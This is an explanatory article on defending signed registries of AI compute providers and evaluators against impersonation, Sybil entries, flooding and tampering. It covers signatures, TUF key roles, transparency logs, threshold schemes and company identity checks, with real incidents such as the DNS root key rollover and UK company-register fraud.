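# Resisting Fake and Mass Registrations in Signed Registries of Compute Providers and AI Evaluators

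## What a signed registry proves, and how fake entries harm its users

A signed registry is a public list that its publisher signs digitally, so that anyone who downloads a copy can check where it came from. In AI, some registries list compute providers, the organisations or people who offer processors on which others run AI workloads. Others list evaluators, who test or audit AI systems and report the results to someone else. The registry operator is the person, body or group that admits entries and signs the list. Each entry ties a name and a public key or hardware identifier to a claim, for example that a certain machine is in a certain company's data centre. A relying party is any person or software that uses the list to decide whom to trust.

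Relying parties use a registry because they cannot easily check providers and evaluators themselves. A hospital that rents processors abroad to train a model on patient records will not send someone to inspect the building. A ministry that needs an AI system audited may not know which auditors are competent.

Existing and planned registries differ considerably. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of technology companies, maintains a database of machines in known data centres. Several members check and sign every entry, according to zkVerify (2025), one of the alliance's members. On public blockchains, the ERC-8004 standard lets anyone who pays a transaction fee register an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own). In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three chains by 13 May 2026. A California law, reproduced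 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state to open an AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with state law without registering. The Californian list might never be digitally signed, since the law requires only publication on a state website, but fake entries would still be a problem.

### Public keys and signatures

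A digital signature depends on two numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives everybody the other, the public key. To sign a list, the operator first runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number called its fingerprint. Changing even one comma in the file produces a different fingerprint. The operator then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the fingerprint.

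A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how signing works. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the list's fingerprint is 5. The operator raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The relying party raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5, which matches the fingerprint. If somebody adds an entry and the list's fingerprint becomes 6, the relying party's calculation still gives 5 and the check fails. A forger could easily recover this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one of those on today's computers.

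Some directories also fingerprint individual records. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a directory of AI agents that uses each record's fingerprint as its address, so an altered record no longer matches the links to it.

A valid signature proves to the relying party only that someone who holds the private key signed this exact file, not that the file's contents are true.

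### One lookup from start to finish

A hypothetical registry lists 200 genuine compute providers and 20 genuine evaluators. A hospital wants to send its patient records to one of the providers, Tern Compute. The hospital's software takes the following steps.

1. The software already contains the operator's public key, because the software's maker installed it in advance. This key is the trust anchor, from which all other checks start.
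2. The software downloads the list and its signature, computes the fingerprint, checks the signature against the trust anchor and looks at the date of the list.
3. It finds the entry for Tern Compute and reads the public key, the hardware identifiers and the claim.
4. It contacts Tern's server and sends a fresh random number. The server signs the number with its own private key, and the software checks that signature against the public key in the entry. A recording of some earlier conversation would fail here, because the number is new each time.
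5. It asks for an attestation, a statement signed by a key inside the chip, which shows what hardware and software are running. It compares the hardware identifier in the attestation with the one in the entry, and only then sends the records.

Something close to the fifth step already works. Intel's TDX technology shields a customer's virtual machine from the cloud company's own software. Flashbots explains how a relying party can extract a platform identifier from a TDX machine's attestation evidence and look it up in a public registry of Google's machines.

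Even if every step succeeds, the hospital's check of Tern Compute gives it answers of very different quality to three separate questions.

The second step establishes whether the list is authentic, provided that the trust anchor is the right key and nobody has stolen the operator's private key.

The fourth step shows only that the server holds the private key that goes with the entry, not that the entry belongs to the company it names. If a fraudster registered as "Tern Compute" with their own key, their server would pass this step. The link between the key and the company depends entirely on what the operator did when it admitted the entry, and later cryptography cannot correct a mistake made then.

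The fifth step helps a little in checking whether the claim is true. An attestation gives evidence of the processor model and the software that started on it. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that it gives no evidence of where the processor is, so it cannot confirm an entry's claim to be in a guarded data centre. Evaluators' claims are even harder to verify, since no chip can attest to good judgement. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* notes the same limit in its security considerations, stating that cryptography can tie a registration file to its agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

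### Five ways to fail

Impersonation means registering or acting under the name of a real organisation without its authority. The impostor uses the organisation's reputation to obtain customers' data or money. If the impostor poses as an evaluator, a developer who wants a clean report under a respected name may also benefit. The relying party sees a familiar name, a valid signature and a server that passes every key check. Impersonation takes little skill where the registry doesn't check names. The August 2025 draft of the blockchain standard *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) left users to verify that a registered web domain belonged to the agent. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum pointed out that a malicious actor could therefore register a non-existent agent under the forum's own domain. Someone would have to check the domain to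 discover that the agent wasn't there.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent parties. Each entry can look legitimate and may even name a properly incorporated company. The only falsehood is that different people control them. The attacker gains influence over any process that counts entries or samples from them, such as random job assignment by software, selection for a review panel or customer ratings. Relying parties wrongly believe they have many independent options.

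Flooding is a cruder attack, in which someone submits enough entries to overwhelm the list, its reviewers or its users. Unlike a Sybil attacker's entries, a flooder's don't need to pass for genuine. A rival might flood a registry to keep honest applicants stuck in a queue, and a Sybil attacker might do it in the hope that tired reviewers will approve a few fake entries. A registry can also fill up without an attack, because registration is cheap and somebody finds it convenient to register in bulk. The relying party then sees a long list in which few entries work. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that declared at least one service, and a declared service may still not answer.

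A real party can also make a false claim under its own name. A provider might advertise a guarded data centre but keep the machine in a garage, or an evaluator might claim expertise in biological risk that it lacks. Either one avoids the cost of providing what it claims. The garage is a security risk because an attacker with physical access to a processor may extract its attestation keys and then forge attestations, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain. The relying party sees a true name, a real address and perhaps a company that it could sue. Thorough identity checks can make the problem worse by lending credibility to a claim that nobody examined.

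The last failure is a tampered or outdated list. Someone who alters the list on its way to the relying party can add a confederate or delete a competitor, and the change will go unnoticed if the relying party's software doesn't check the signature. An outdated list is harder to detect because its signature is still valid, so the software must also check the date. Otherwise, the relying party may trust someone the operator has since removed, or a thief whose stolen key has since gone through revocation (the public withdrawal of an entry or key before it expires). Protections against tampering can also prolong the use of old data. In the directory that Muscariello and colleagues describe, software that receives a corrupted index rejects it and may go back to the previous one for a grace period. This keeps the service running, but it would also let an attacker who can corrupt every new copy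 keep some users on the old one until the period ends.

Even a fresh list can contain a stale entry. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* compares the alliance's hardware record to a car's VIN, which identifies the vehicle but not its current location. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe the same problem for processors, where a dishonest data centre operator removes an endorsed machine from the building and the machine keeps passing the check until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory.

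### How many fakes it takes

The harm from a batch of fakes depends on how the relying party chooses among entries. If one attacker added 1,800 fakes to the invented registry of 200 genuine compute providers, software that picked an entry uniformly at random would have a 90% chance of choosing a fake. Even if the operator then removed nine out of every ten fakes and no genuine providers, 180 of the remaining 380 entries would be fake, and a random choice would still pick a fake 47% of the time.

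Choosing at random may sound careless, but for evaluators it has a respectable purpose, namely to stop a developer from picking a friendly one. Suppose that the registry draws panels of three by lot from its 20 genuine evaluators and that the majority decides. An attacker now adds *f* fakes who all vote together. The attacker controls the verdict whenever the panel contains two or three fakes. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*, the probability is

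[C(*f*, 2) × 20 + C(*f*, 3)] / C(*f* + 20, 3).

With five fakes this comes to (10 × 20 + 10) / 2,300, or about 9%.

| Fakes added to 20 genuine evaluators | Share of the list that is fake | Chance of at least one fake on the panel | Chance of a fake majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 33% | 72% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 40 | 67% | 97% | 74% |

The third column matters if one bad member can do harm alone, say by leaking the confidential model that the panel is testing. Five fakes give the attacker even odds of getting at least one onto any given panel. The last column shows that enlarging the panel helps only while the fakes are a minority of the list. With five fakes on the list, a panel of three has a fake majority 9% of the time, and a panel of five just under 4%. With 20 fakes the larger panel makes no difference, and with 40 it raises the attacker's chance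 of a majority from 74% to 80%.

The attack on the providers took 1,800 entries, but the attack on the evaluators took only 20. Small registries of specialists are easy to swamp, and a reviewer who would surely notice 1,800 new applications might not suspect 20 spread over a year.

A relying party that already knows whom it wants faces a different risk. The hospital that looks up Tern Compute by name is not harmed by 1,800 unfamiliar entries, since it will never click on them, but a single entry impersonating Tern can deceive it. The worst case is probably when the real Tern never registered, because then the list contains no second "Tern Compute" to arouse suspicion. Strict name checks would protect the hospital, but removing every Sybil entry would not. Those checks might do little for somebody who chooses at random, because one owner can set up many companies that are all truthfully named.

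Many relying parties simply sort the list by rating. This exposes them to another form of the Sybil problem, because fake customers can write the ratings. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a software buyer that converts a public reputation score directly into a decision to pay can put any amount at risk, because the score doesn't limit its possible loss.

### What an entry certifies

The registry operator's first task is therefore to write down exactly what an entry certifies. This requires no cryptography, but it is more work than it sounds. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what an AI agent's identity should bind together: the operator of the agent, the service endpoint (the network address where it answers), the model or software version, the authority over its wallet, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour. Each of these is a separate statement that can become false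 independently of the others. The company behind an agent may stay the same for years while the software version changes every week, so a registry operator that certifies both has to recertify the version every week.

California's law shows why such a statement is useful and how customers can miss it. According to the text at CalMatters, the state will publish what the auditor supplies, including its name, its certifications and a description of its services, next to a prominent notice that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement. The notice is clear to anyone who reads the website, but the law also requires auditors to display their registration number on all advertising for these audits, and it does not require the notice there. A customer who sees the number in a brochure could easily mistake it for a seal of approval.

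A usable statement for Tern Compute might read: "On 3 September 2026 the operator confirmed that the holder of this key controls the company's web domain and acts for the company with this registration number. The operator has not inspected any machines." The first sentence answers the hospital's second question as of that date. The hospital can see from the last sentence that its third question is still open, so it can look for evidence elsewhere or keep its patient records in-house.

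The operator needs the statement as much as the hospital does, because without one it has no clear basis for removing anybody. If Tern's machines turn out to be in a garage, the entry above is still true, and Tern can fairly object to its removal. The operator could remove the entry if it had certified that the machines were in a data centre, because it would then be false.

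## Signing the list and getting the first keys to users

After the operator decides what Tern Compute's entry certifies, the entry must reach the hospital unaltered and up to date. Signing the whole list with one key is a poor way to do this. If the list changes every day, the key has to be kept on a networked computer, where a thief could steal it and sign any list. The operator would then have no safe way to replace the key, because the hospital's software trusts no other.

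Software makers met the same problem when they began to distribute updates. *A Look in the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. It found weaknesses in all ten that an attacker could exploit by intercepting network traffic or by running a mirror, a server that hands out copies of the official files. The Update Framework (TUF) is designed to withstand such attacks and to limit the damage from stolen keys. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) set out its principles, and a public specification now defines the details. A registry's list is also a file that users must keep current, so the same design can be used almost unchanged.

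### Checking a list step by step

TUF divides the signing among four kinds of key, and the keys used most often have the least power. Root keys sign a file that lists all the other keys, and their holders keep them offline and seldom use them. Targets keys sign the fingerprints of the content, here the registry's lists. A snapshot key signs an inventory of current version numbers. A timestamp key certifies only the latest inventory, and it has to be on a server because it signs every day.

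The holders of the targets keys can also delegate signing. Suppose one team at the registry maintains the list of providers and another maintains a list of withdrawn keys. The holders of the targets keys sign a statement that each team's key is valid only for its own list. Each team then signs a short cover file that gives its list's version number, expiry date, length and fingerprint.

The hospital's software does the following.

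1. It starts from root file number 4, which its maker packed into the program. This file is the trust anchor. It names five root keys and requires signatures from three of them. The software asks the server for number 5 and accepts it only if enough of the keys named in number 4 *and* enough of those named in number 5 have signed it. It repeats this until the server has no newer root file, and then checks that the last one has not expired.
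2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature. It refuses the file if the version number is lower than the last one it accepted or if the expiry date has passed.
3. It downloads the inventory, whose fingerprint must match the one in the timestamp file. No list may have a lower version number than before.
4. It downloads the two cover files. Each must have a valid signature, a current date and exactly the version number in the inventory.
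5. It downloads the lists themselves, stops if either runs past its stated length, and compares the fingerprints. Only then does it look up Tern Compute.

The lookup has many parts, but each blocks a particular attack. Suppose a thief steals Tern's key in June and the operator withdraws it in July. Without version numbers, someone on the hospital's network could replay the June files, which still have valid signatures, and the hospital would send its records to the thief.

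Version numbers don't help if the attacker withholds everything newer than June, because the software never receives a lower number. The expiry date limits how long this attack can last. If the timestamp file lasts one day and the hospital's clock is right, the attacker can keep the hospital on the old list for at most a day before the software refuses to continue.

The inventory prevents an attacker from combining files from different dates. Without it, an attacker could serve September's list of providers with June's list of withdrawn keys. Both lists would be genuine, so a new user's software, which has no earlier versions to compare them against, would accept them.

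Dividing up the keys limits what a thief gains from any one of them. Someone who steals the timestamp key can hide new lists until the inventory expires, but can't add an entry. The thief can also sign a file with an enormous version number, after which the hospital's software would reject every legitimate file as too old. The TUF specification addresses this by having the software discard the version numbers it remembers for the timestamp and snapshot files when a new root file replaces either key.

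A drawback of strict checking is that the operator's own mistakes lock users out. DENIC, which runs the .de internet domain, made such a mistake during a routine key change on 5 May 2026. According to DENIC's *Final Report* (2026), an error in its in-house code made most of its signatures invalid, and access to .de domains suffered for about three hours. If an AI registry's timestamp expired after one day, any outage longer than that would cut off its users. A one-week timestamp might suit a small operator with no night staff better, but it would also give an attacker a week to act.

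### When users receive different lists

TUF doesn't protect the hospital from a dishonest operator, or from a thief or a government that controls enough of the operator's keys. Whoever controls those keys can sign two versions of list number 41, an honest one for the public and one for the hospital alone in which Tern's entry contains the attacker's key. The hospital's copy passes all five steps, and Tern's staff see nothing wrong when they look at the public list.

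A transparency log makes this much harder to hide. The log takes the fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains, which summarises the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the log's server supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and the relying party recomputes the summary. This takes eight fingerprints for a registry of 220 entries and twenty for a million. A similar short proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unaltered. If the hospital's software accepts only entries with a proof that they are in the log, the false Tern key must appear there, where Tern's staff can find it.

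Website certificates already work this way. In July 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, produced a false certificate for Google's domains, which a user in Iran reported publicly about seven weeks later. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, and the major browsers now generally reject a new certificate without evidence that its issuer has submitted it to the logs. The logs give a domain's owner a chance to notice a false certificate but don't stop anyone from issuing one, so they do little for an owner who never checks them.

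The log's operator could also cheat by showing one log to the hospital and another to everyone else. Independent co-signers, usually called witnesses, guard against this. Each witness remembers the last summary it signed and signs a new one only with proof that the new log extends the old one. It doesn't inspect the entries, so this takes little computation. If there are *n* witnesses and the hospital requires signatures from *k* of them, two conflicting logs need *k* signatures each, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must sign both. With three of five, an attacker needs only one corrupt witness, provided the attacker can also show two of the honest witnesses only one log and the other two only the other. With four of five, the attacker needs three corrupt witnesses.

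### What a threshold rule is worth

A TUF root file sets a threshold signature rule for each kind of key, so that a file is valid only if a set number of separate holders have signed it. Suppose that each of the five root keys has a 5% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others. Under a 3-of-5 rule a thief needs three or more, and the probability of getting them is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

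where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three or four keys out of five. That is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for an operator with one key.

Holders also lose keys by forgetting a password, leaving the organisation or dying. If each key has an independent 5% chance of loss, the same arithmetic gives the chance that too few keys remain to sign anything.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the operator cannot |
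|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

If the operator requires all five signatures, one lost key is enough to stop it from signing. An operator that can't reach its root threshold can't appoint new keys either, so the root file eventually expires, every user's software stops, and the operator has to distribute new software to all of them. The figures assume that nobody replaces a key during the year, so an operator that notices a loss and appoints a new holder within a month does better than they indicate.

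The calculation also assumes that each key is stolen independently of the others, which is its weakest assumption. Suppose all five holders keep their keys in devices from one vendor, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all of those devices. The thief's chance rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and nearly all of that comes from the shared flaw. If only two of the five holders use that vendor, a thief who exploits the flaw still needs one more key, and the total chance is about 0.26%, ignoring flaws in the other devices.

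*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes one such flaw. For years, a code library from the chip maker Infineon had produced RSA keys whose private half an attacker could work out from the public half at a practical cost. The library was in smartcards, identity cards and laptops sold under many brands, so five holders who had each bought a different brand could all have had weak keys, however well they guarded them.

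Shared staff are just as dangerous. The Ronin bridge, which moved cryptocurrency between blockchains for an online game, required five signatures out of nine. In March 2022 thieves obtained five keys and took roughly $600 million. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine signing machines. An organisation of players had also let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period, and nobody withdrew the permission afterwards, so compromising Sky Mavis alone was enough to reach the threshold. An operator should count how few companies, people or products a thief would have to compromise to reach its own threshold.

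### The first installation

Every check so far starts from the root file inside the hospital's program, so none of them can show that this file is the right one. Whoever ships the program chooses this trust anchor. That may be the registry operator, a hospital software vendor or the operating system's maker, and the hospital has to trust that party as much as it trusts the registry.

Most newcomers would download the program from a website and rely on the browser's padlock, but attackers can sometimes get the padlock too. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) relays an account of one such incident, in the third quarter of 2026, from Curator, a company that sells protection against network attacks. The attackers announced a false route to part of the address space of the hosting company Hetzner, where Softaculous, which makes the server management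 program Virtualizor, kept its update server. The false route passed the standard validity check because of how the records for those addresses were configured. It brought part of Softaculous's traffic to the attackers' machines, which let them obtain a valid certificate for the company's domains and send some of its customers a malicious update. A new customer who downloaded a program in those hours would have seen the correct address and the padlock. If the website displayed the fingerprint of the correct key, the attackers could have changed that too.

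Attackers can spread infected software without controlling the official website if users can't reach that site. *OnionPoison* (Kaspersky, 2022) describes an infected installer for Tor Browser, an anonymous browsing program, that spread through a link on a popular Chinese-language YouTube channel. China blocks the official site, so viewers had little to compare the installer with.

A newcomer can best check the key by comparing its fingerprint with a copy from a second channel that the same attacker is unlikely to control, such as a signed paper contract, a government gazette or a call to another hospital that has used the registry for a year. Two pages on one web domain don't count as two channels. The vendor can make this check once for all its customers, which is probably more realistic than expecting each hospital to do it.

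Tor, the network behind Tor Browser, hides its users' activity by passing their traffic through relays, which are computers run by volunteers. The software comes with the key fingerprints of nine directory authorities, servers whose operators the Tor Project trusts. Every hour, the authorities vote on which relays are working, combine the votes into one list and sign it. A user's software accepts the list if more than half of the authorities have signed it. Each authority keeps a long-term identity key offline and uses it to certify a signing key for some months at a time. The authority can therefore change its signing key without a new release of Tor, but changing its identity key requires one.

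Tor's threshold makes the service easier to interrupt. *Five Minutes of DDoS Brings down Tor* (2025) showed in a controlled environment that flooding a majority of the authorities with traffic for five minutes could prevent them from agreeing on a list. Luo, Zhang and colleagues estimated that doing this continually would cost about $53 a month.

The European Union distributes its first keys through its official gazette, the *Official Journal*. Each member state signs a trusted list of the companies it has approved to provide electronic signatures and similar services. The European Commission signs a master list, the List of Trusted Lists, which gives the address of every national list and the certificates that verify it. A newcomer therefore needs only the Commission's certificates, which the Commission publishes in the *Journal*. When these certificates change, the Commission issues an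 intermediate list, signed with an old key, that contains the new ones. Software can follow these lists from the certificates in the *Journal* to the current ones, as TUF software works through the numbered root files. Unlike Tor, the EU requires only one signature on each list.

### Changing the DNS root key

The domain name system (DNS), which converts names such as web addresses into network addresses, gives the best evidence of what happens when an operator changes a key that millions of machines depend on. Its signed version, DNSSEC, starts from one root key, which resolvers (the servers that look up names for users) must already have. IANA, the body that manages the root, uses this key only to sign shorter-lived working keys. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* describes the events at which staff and trusted community representatives do this signing. There are usually four a year, and each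 typically covers three months. At least three of seven representatives must take part to unlock the signing device. Resolvers receive one ordinary signature, so this threshold protects access to the key but does not protect against a flaw that exposes it.

*Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) explains that the old root key has to sign the new one because no higher authority can vouch for it. Resolvers that update automatically trust the new key only after seeing it, with the old key's valid signature, for 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a thief who used a stolen key to introduce their own would have to keep up the deception for over a month, which gives the real operator time to notice. The delay also prevents resolvers from learning a replacement key quickly in an emergency, which is one reason to publish a spare long in advance. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust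 Anchors and Rollovers* describes a plan to change the key every three years and publish each successor about two years early, so that it is ready if the current key has to be replaced.

IANA first planned to change the root key in October 2017. Wessels and Arends (2026) recall in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that resolvers had just begun to report which keys they trusted, and that the reports were confusing. Some resolvers listed keys that had never existed in the root, and others seemed to have the new key one day and not the next. The organisers postponed the change by a year and used the time to contact software developers who had forgotten to include the new key. The change on 11 October 2018 caused only a few disruptions.

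The second change was delayed. The pandemic interfered with the ceremonies, and the organisers had to abandon a key they generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the devices that protected it. They bought devices from another vendor and generated a new key in 2024. It appeared in the root on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was due to take over.

Even so, nobody could say with confidence how many users were ready. Wessels and Arends reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports had the new key after about 500 days. In April 2026, Huston tested users instead of resolvers by showing them advertisements that triggered special lookups. Slightly fewer than half of the users whose resolvers appeared to support the test also appeared to trust the new key. He considered this result improbable and suspected the method, because a failed lookup often causes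 a user's device to try another resolver, which spoils the test.

The outcome supports his suspicion. The new key took over on 11 October 2026, and if half of those users had lacked it, the failures would have been obvious. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays a 15 October statement from ICANN, the organisation responsible for the root. ICANN said that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* also reports no major disruption in the first days, though it describes an administrator whose mail servers, on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, had stopped resolving signed domains.

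It also mentioned a complaint about ASUS routers, and Niiranen (2026) tested one in *ASUS missed the key*. His router was a year old and had the latest official software, released on 31 August 2026, which still contained only the old key. Reddit's main page loaded, but its images did not, because they came from other addresses and the router rejected the valid answers for those. Two unrelated sites also failed. An unofficial version of the router's software had included the new key since February. The lookups worked again when he bypassed the signature check, which is worrying because the easiest fix for an annoyed user is to turn the protection off.

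Old keys are also hard to withdraw. IANA plans to publish the outgoing key with a "revoked" mark from 11 January to 22 March 2027. According to slides hosted by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, the mark signals to resolvers that the key is no longer valid. A machine that is switched off for those ten weeks will miss it. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still had the first root key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation. Huston suggests that software packages with outdated keys may be responsible.

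An AI registry with a few hundred relying parties can, unlike IANA, ask each one to confirm that its software has the new key before the old key stops signing. It should also test the change on equipment it doesn't maintain, since the ASUS router would have passed any test that checked only whether the manufacturer's latest software was installed.

### After a theft

The operator's next step depends on which key the thief has. The root holders replace a stolen targets key by signing a new root file, and the targets holders replace a team's stolen delegated key by signing a new delegation. Users' software picks up either change at its next check. The operator then has to find out what the thief signed. A transparency log helps because it contains every entry that users could have accepted. Without one, the operator can only compare its own records with whatever copies users kept.

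If a thief has fewer root keys than the threshold requires, the remaining holders can replace the stolen ones without rushing. Tor was in this position in January 2010, when the Tor Project discovered that intruders had broken into two of the seven directory authorities it had at the time. Signing a false list would have required keys from four. The project still gave both authorities new identity keys and asked all users to upgrade.

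A thief who steals enough root keys to meet the signing threshold can do everything the operator can, including appoint new root keys and lock out the real holders. Users can then no longer tell from messages within the system which of the two is the real operator. The operator has to repeat the first installation under worse conditions, shipping new software with new keys and persuading every user that the warning is genuine. Recovery will go faster if the operator already has a phone number for each relying party and has agreed in advance with the software's vendor who may order a replacement.

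### A genuine list of fakes

All these protections secure the list on its way from the operator to the hospital, but they don't keep out fakes that the operator itself admits. Cappos and colleagues demonstrated this in the same study of package managers. They rented a server, invented a company and an administrator, and applied to run an official mirror for five Linux distributions, all of which accepted them. Any user who checked the official list of mirrors would have found the fictitious company on it. Tor's authorities have also signed accurate lists that included fake relays.

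The same is true of public blockchains on a larger scale. The ERC-8004 agent registries have an append-only record that anyone can inspect, and no single party can easily show different users different versions of it, but most of the entries that Xiong and colleagues counted were unusable.

Extra signatures help keep out fake entries only if each signer checks the entry before signing. Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance are supposed to do this for machines in data centres. Suppose an AI registry has five signers, and four of them rely on the first one's review. A thief would still need several keys to forge the list, but an impostor calling itself Tern Compute would have to fool only one person.

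## Checking that an applicant is the organisation it names

When someone applies for an entry and claims to act for Tern Compute, the registry's reviewer has to find out whether Tern Compute exists and whether the applicant is authorised to act for it. Most checks establish only one of these, so an impostor relies on the registry operator checking one and assuming the other.

### From an email to a visit

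The easiest check is to email the applicant a link to click. A click proves that the applicant can read mail sent to that address. This is also easy for an impostor to pass, because anyone can open a free account in Tern's name, and traders sell accounts that have already passed such checks. An address at Tern's own domain is better evidence, but a former employee whose account nobody closed, or a thief with a stolen password, could also use one.

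To check that an applicant controls a web domain, the operator gives it a random code to publish in the domain's DNS records, which normally only the domain's holder can change. Software does this check in seconds. An impostor can pass by registering a similar name, such as tern-compute.net, for about $10 a year, or by buying Tern's old domain after it lapses. Some attackers divert network traffic instead. Since September 2025, issuers of website certificates have had to repeat their domain checks from several places on the internet, because a diversion often affects only part of it. A registry operator can do the same, though the attackers who diverted Softaculous's traffic in 2026 still obtained a certificate.

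Company records show whether a company with the name given exists, where it is registered and whether it is still active. They are free to look up in Britain. A match doesn't show that the applicant represents the company, because anyone can copy the details from the same public page. The reviewer should fetch the record directly from the register rather than rely on an uploaded certificate of incorporation, since AI image generators can produce a convincing one.

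A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for an organisation in a worldwide database overseen by the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF). It costs very roughly $50 to $100 a year. The code is public, so quoting it doesn't prove that an applicant is the organisation. GLEIF's verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds a chain of signatures. GLEIF vouches for approved issuers, an issuer signs a credential for the company, and further credentials name the people who may act for it. Before signing, the issuer must check the identity of the company's representatives and have them sign a fresh challenge in a live session, usually by video. An applicant who can use these credentials has answered both of the reviewer's questions. An impostor would have to steal a representative's key or deceive an issuer, perhaps with the help of a false filing in the national register on which the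 LEI record is based. The scheme is young, and an operator that required a vLEI today would probably turn away most honest applicants.

The reviewer can also call Tern on a number from a source that the applicant doesn't control, such as an old contract, and ask a director to confirm the application. The call tests the applicant's authority directly and may take half an hour of staff time. Impostors can defeat this check by planting their own number in a business directory or by having Tern's calls forwarded. Staff should never accept an incoming call as confirmation, because an impostor could ring the registry using a cloned voice, which is of little use when the reviewer dials the right number.

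A visit costs several hundred dollars or more with travel. The visitor meets Tern's officers at a known address and examines their identity documents. The address, like the phone number, shouldn't come from the application, because a fraudster can rent an office for a day and put a sign on the door.

### False filings in the UK company register

All the checks on a company eventually depend on an official register, and the British one shows how much false information a register can hold. Companies House, which runs it, long accepted filings with little verification. Credit Connect's *New Companies House measures begin* summarises an official report, which found that the agency's queries and removals had affected 100,400 companies, often because someone had hijacked an innocent person's identity or address. Companies House's *Then and now* (2025) reports that between March 2024 and October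 2025 the agency removed false entries for 82,600 registered offices, 66,900 company officers' addresses and 55,100 addresses of "people with significant control" (a company's owners or controllers).

Since 18 November 2025, nobody can form a company until its directors have verified their identity. Existing directors had up to a year from that date to do so. The government's route is free, and Companies House (2025) lists three ways to use it: a phone app, security questions online or a visit to a Post Office. Directors can instead use an authorised firm, such as an accountant, which may charge.

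A year later about 90% of live companies had complied, and the process had led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that 12.18 million appointments had been verified, or 83% of those on the register, which leaves about 2.5 million unverified. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026) points out that these appointments are roles, not people, and one person may hold many.

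The agency also said that better detection had stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations. Enforcement against unverified directors has been mild so far. Figures obtained for Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* show that the agency sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026. ABC Money reports that in September 2026 a court fined three people between £80 and £307 for acting as directors without verification, the first convictions for this offence. Fines of that size would do little to deter someone who planned to steal a hospital's patient records.

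These official figures count the people who completed the check, not the false identities that passed it. A verified director may also be a stooge paid to lend their real name. The person who files a company's papers doesn't have to verify their identity yet. Companies House left that requirement to a later phase, and Irwin Mitchell's *Identity verification* (2026) reported in March that the timetable for it had changed.

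The reforms also introduced a new weakness. To change a company's details online, a user normally needs that company's secret authentication code (Marjoribanks, 2026, *Companies House issues security statement regarding WebFiling security issue*). An update in October 2025 let logged-in users get around this requirement. They might have been able to file a change of director at somebody else's company (HSF Kramer, 2026, *WebFiling security issue*). The flaw remained until 13 March 2026. Companies House said it had no evidence of misuse at that stage, according to the Chartered Governance Institute's *Companies House WebFiling security issue*.

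A registry reviewer who relied on the record during those five months could have phoned a "director" appointed by an attacker. A recent change of director or address is therefore a reason to speak to someone who held office before the change.

### A second Stripe, Inc

Even an accurate company record doesn't stop impersonation, because company names aren't unique. In 2017 Ian Carroll, a blogger testing website certificates, formed a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc. The well-known payment processor of the same name was incorporated in Delaware, and each US state keeps its own register, as Typewritten's *Final part of phishing with EV* explains.

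Carroll then obtained an extended validation (EV) certificate from Comodo CA. Issuers of these certificates check the company's legal existence, the applicant's authority and control of the domain, and Carroll passed these checks without lying. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes his estimate that everything took less than an hour of his time and cost about $177. Willison (2017) observed that Apple's Safari browser displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the web address, so a fraudster who did the same would not have needed a convincing domain.

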